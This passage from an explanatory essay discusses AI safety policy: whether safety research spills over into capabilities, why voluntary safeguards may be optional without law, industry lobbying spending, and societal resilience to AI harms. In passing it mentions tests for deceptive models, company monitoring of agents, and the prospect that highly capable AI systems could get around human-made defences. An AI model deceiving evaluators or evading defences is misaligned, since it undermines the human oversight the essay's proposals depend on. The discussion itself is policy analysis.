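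Publication also has drawbacks. If a company had to reveal its best methods, it might avoid testing them in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. Any capability gains it published would help every rival, including those with weaker safeguards. The proposal therefore allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and lets researchers ask auditors to keep other details secret.

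Safety research can also advance capabilities, and this spillover matters more when a company uses less of its compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research. This would make little difference at a company that already uses 64% for capability research, but it would double the effective amount under the proposed minimums, which leave only 5%.

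In Gan's model, spillover is a reason to do more safety research, because it makes up for some of the delay and lost services. But it also makes a good rule harder to choose in advance. Gan compared fixed rules across 13 assumptions about how safety research works. Without spillover, a rule chosen in advance kept the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what it would be under the best fixed rule, chosen by a regulator who knew which assumption was true. With spillover, the gap was as large as 5.9 points, even at the baseline limit on lost services. The model covers only a single company, and if several are racing, a faster pace could make all of them less careful.

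### Research that nobody has to use

The Counterfactual also argues that without legislation, every advance in technical safety is "effectively optional". A company can decide that a better safeguard costs too much. Some harm has little to do with alignment. The post's example is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children after the US military used an AI-enabled system to help select targets. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November. Research on making models follow instructions wouldn't have corrected any of these faults.

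Safety research could even be harmful. A method that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful to whoever controls it, and a commenter on the post expects the benefit to go to the companies' owners. A safeguard that works just well enough to reassure customers could also help a company release a system it should have withheld.

These are good arguments for spending on policy as well, and the next dollar may well do more there. According to the post, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the main safety groups, spent $310,000. But rules also depend on technical research, because a law can't usefully require a test for deception if nobody has invented a reliable one. Bengio and colleagues ask for both research and regulation for this reason, and the research they want to fund includes tests of dangerous capabilities.

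Regulation also might not lead companies to do enough research. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on the risk a company may create each month, but concedes that these might give companies too little reason to study problems that are years away. Companies adopt some safety methods without a law requiring them, as OpenAI did when it began to monitor its agents more closely. Not all technical work is optional, but many expensive precautions that mainly benefit other people probably are.

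### Resilience outside the laboratory

Making AI systems safe is only one way to prevent harm from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences. They describe resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, as "the most neglected component today". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so it won't be enough to align a few companies' models or keep dangerous ones from spreading. If anyone can download a model that finds security flaws, hospitals need to fix the flaws in their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues have an interest in making this case, since they were announcing a new organisation that will work on resilience, but their argument is strong while the best open models are only months behind the frontier.

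The claim of neglect is becoming harder to defend, at least in funding. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That sum also covered health research when OpenAI first announced it in 2025, and the foundation will probably spend only a small part of it on resilience this year. Even so, the commitment is far larger than any made to technical safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the defences needed against biological threats. In cybersecurity, the foundation expects to focus on important organisations that can't afford to protect themselves as well as large companies can.

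Much of this would help whether an attack came from a terrorist, a careless company or an AI system acting on its own, and better air cleaning would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. But resilience may not be enough against systems much more capable than people. Bengio and colleagues list it among the research that needs funding, but warn that such systems will eventually get around human-made defences. Defenders would then need powerful AI of their own, and would first have to know how to make it safe.
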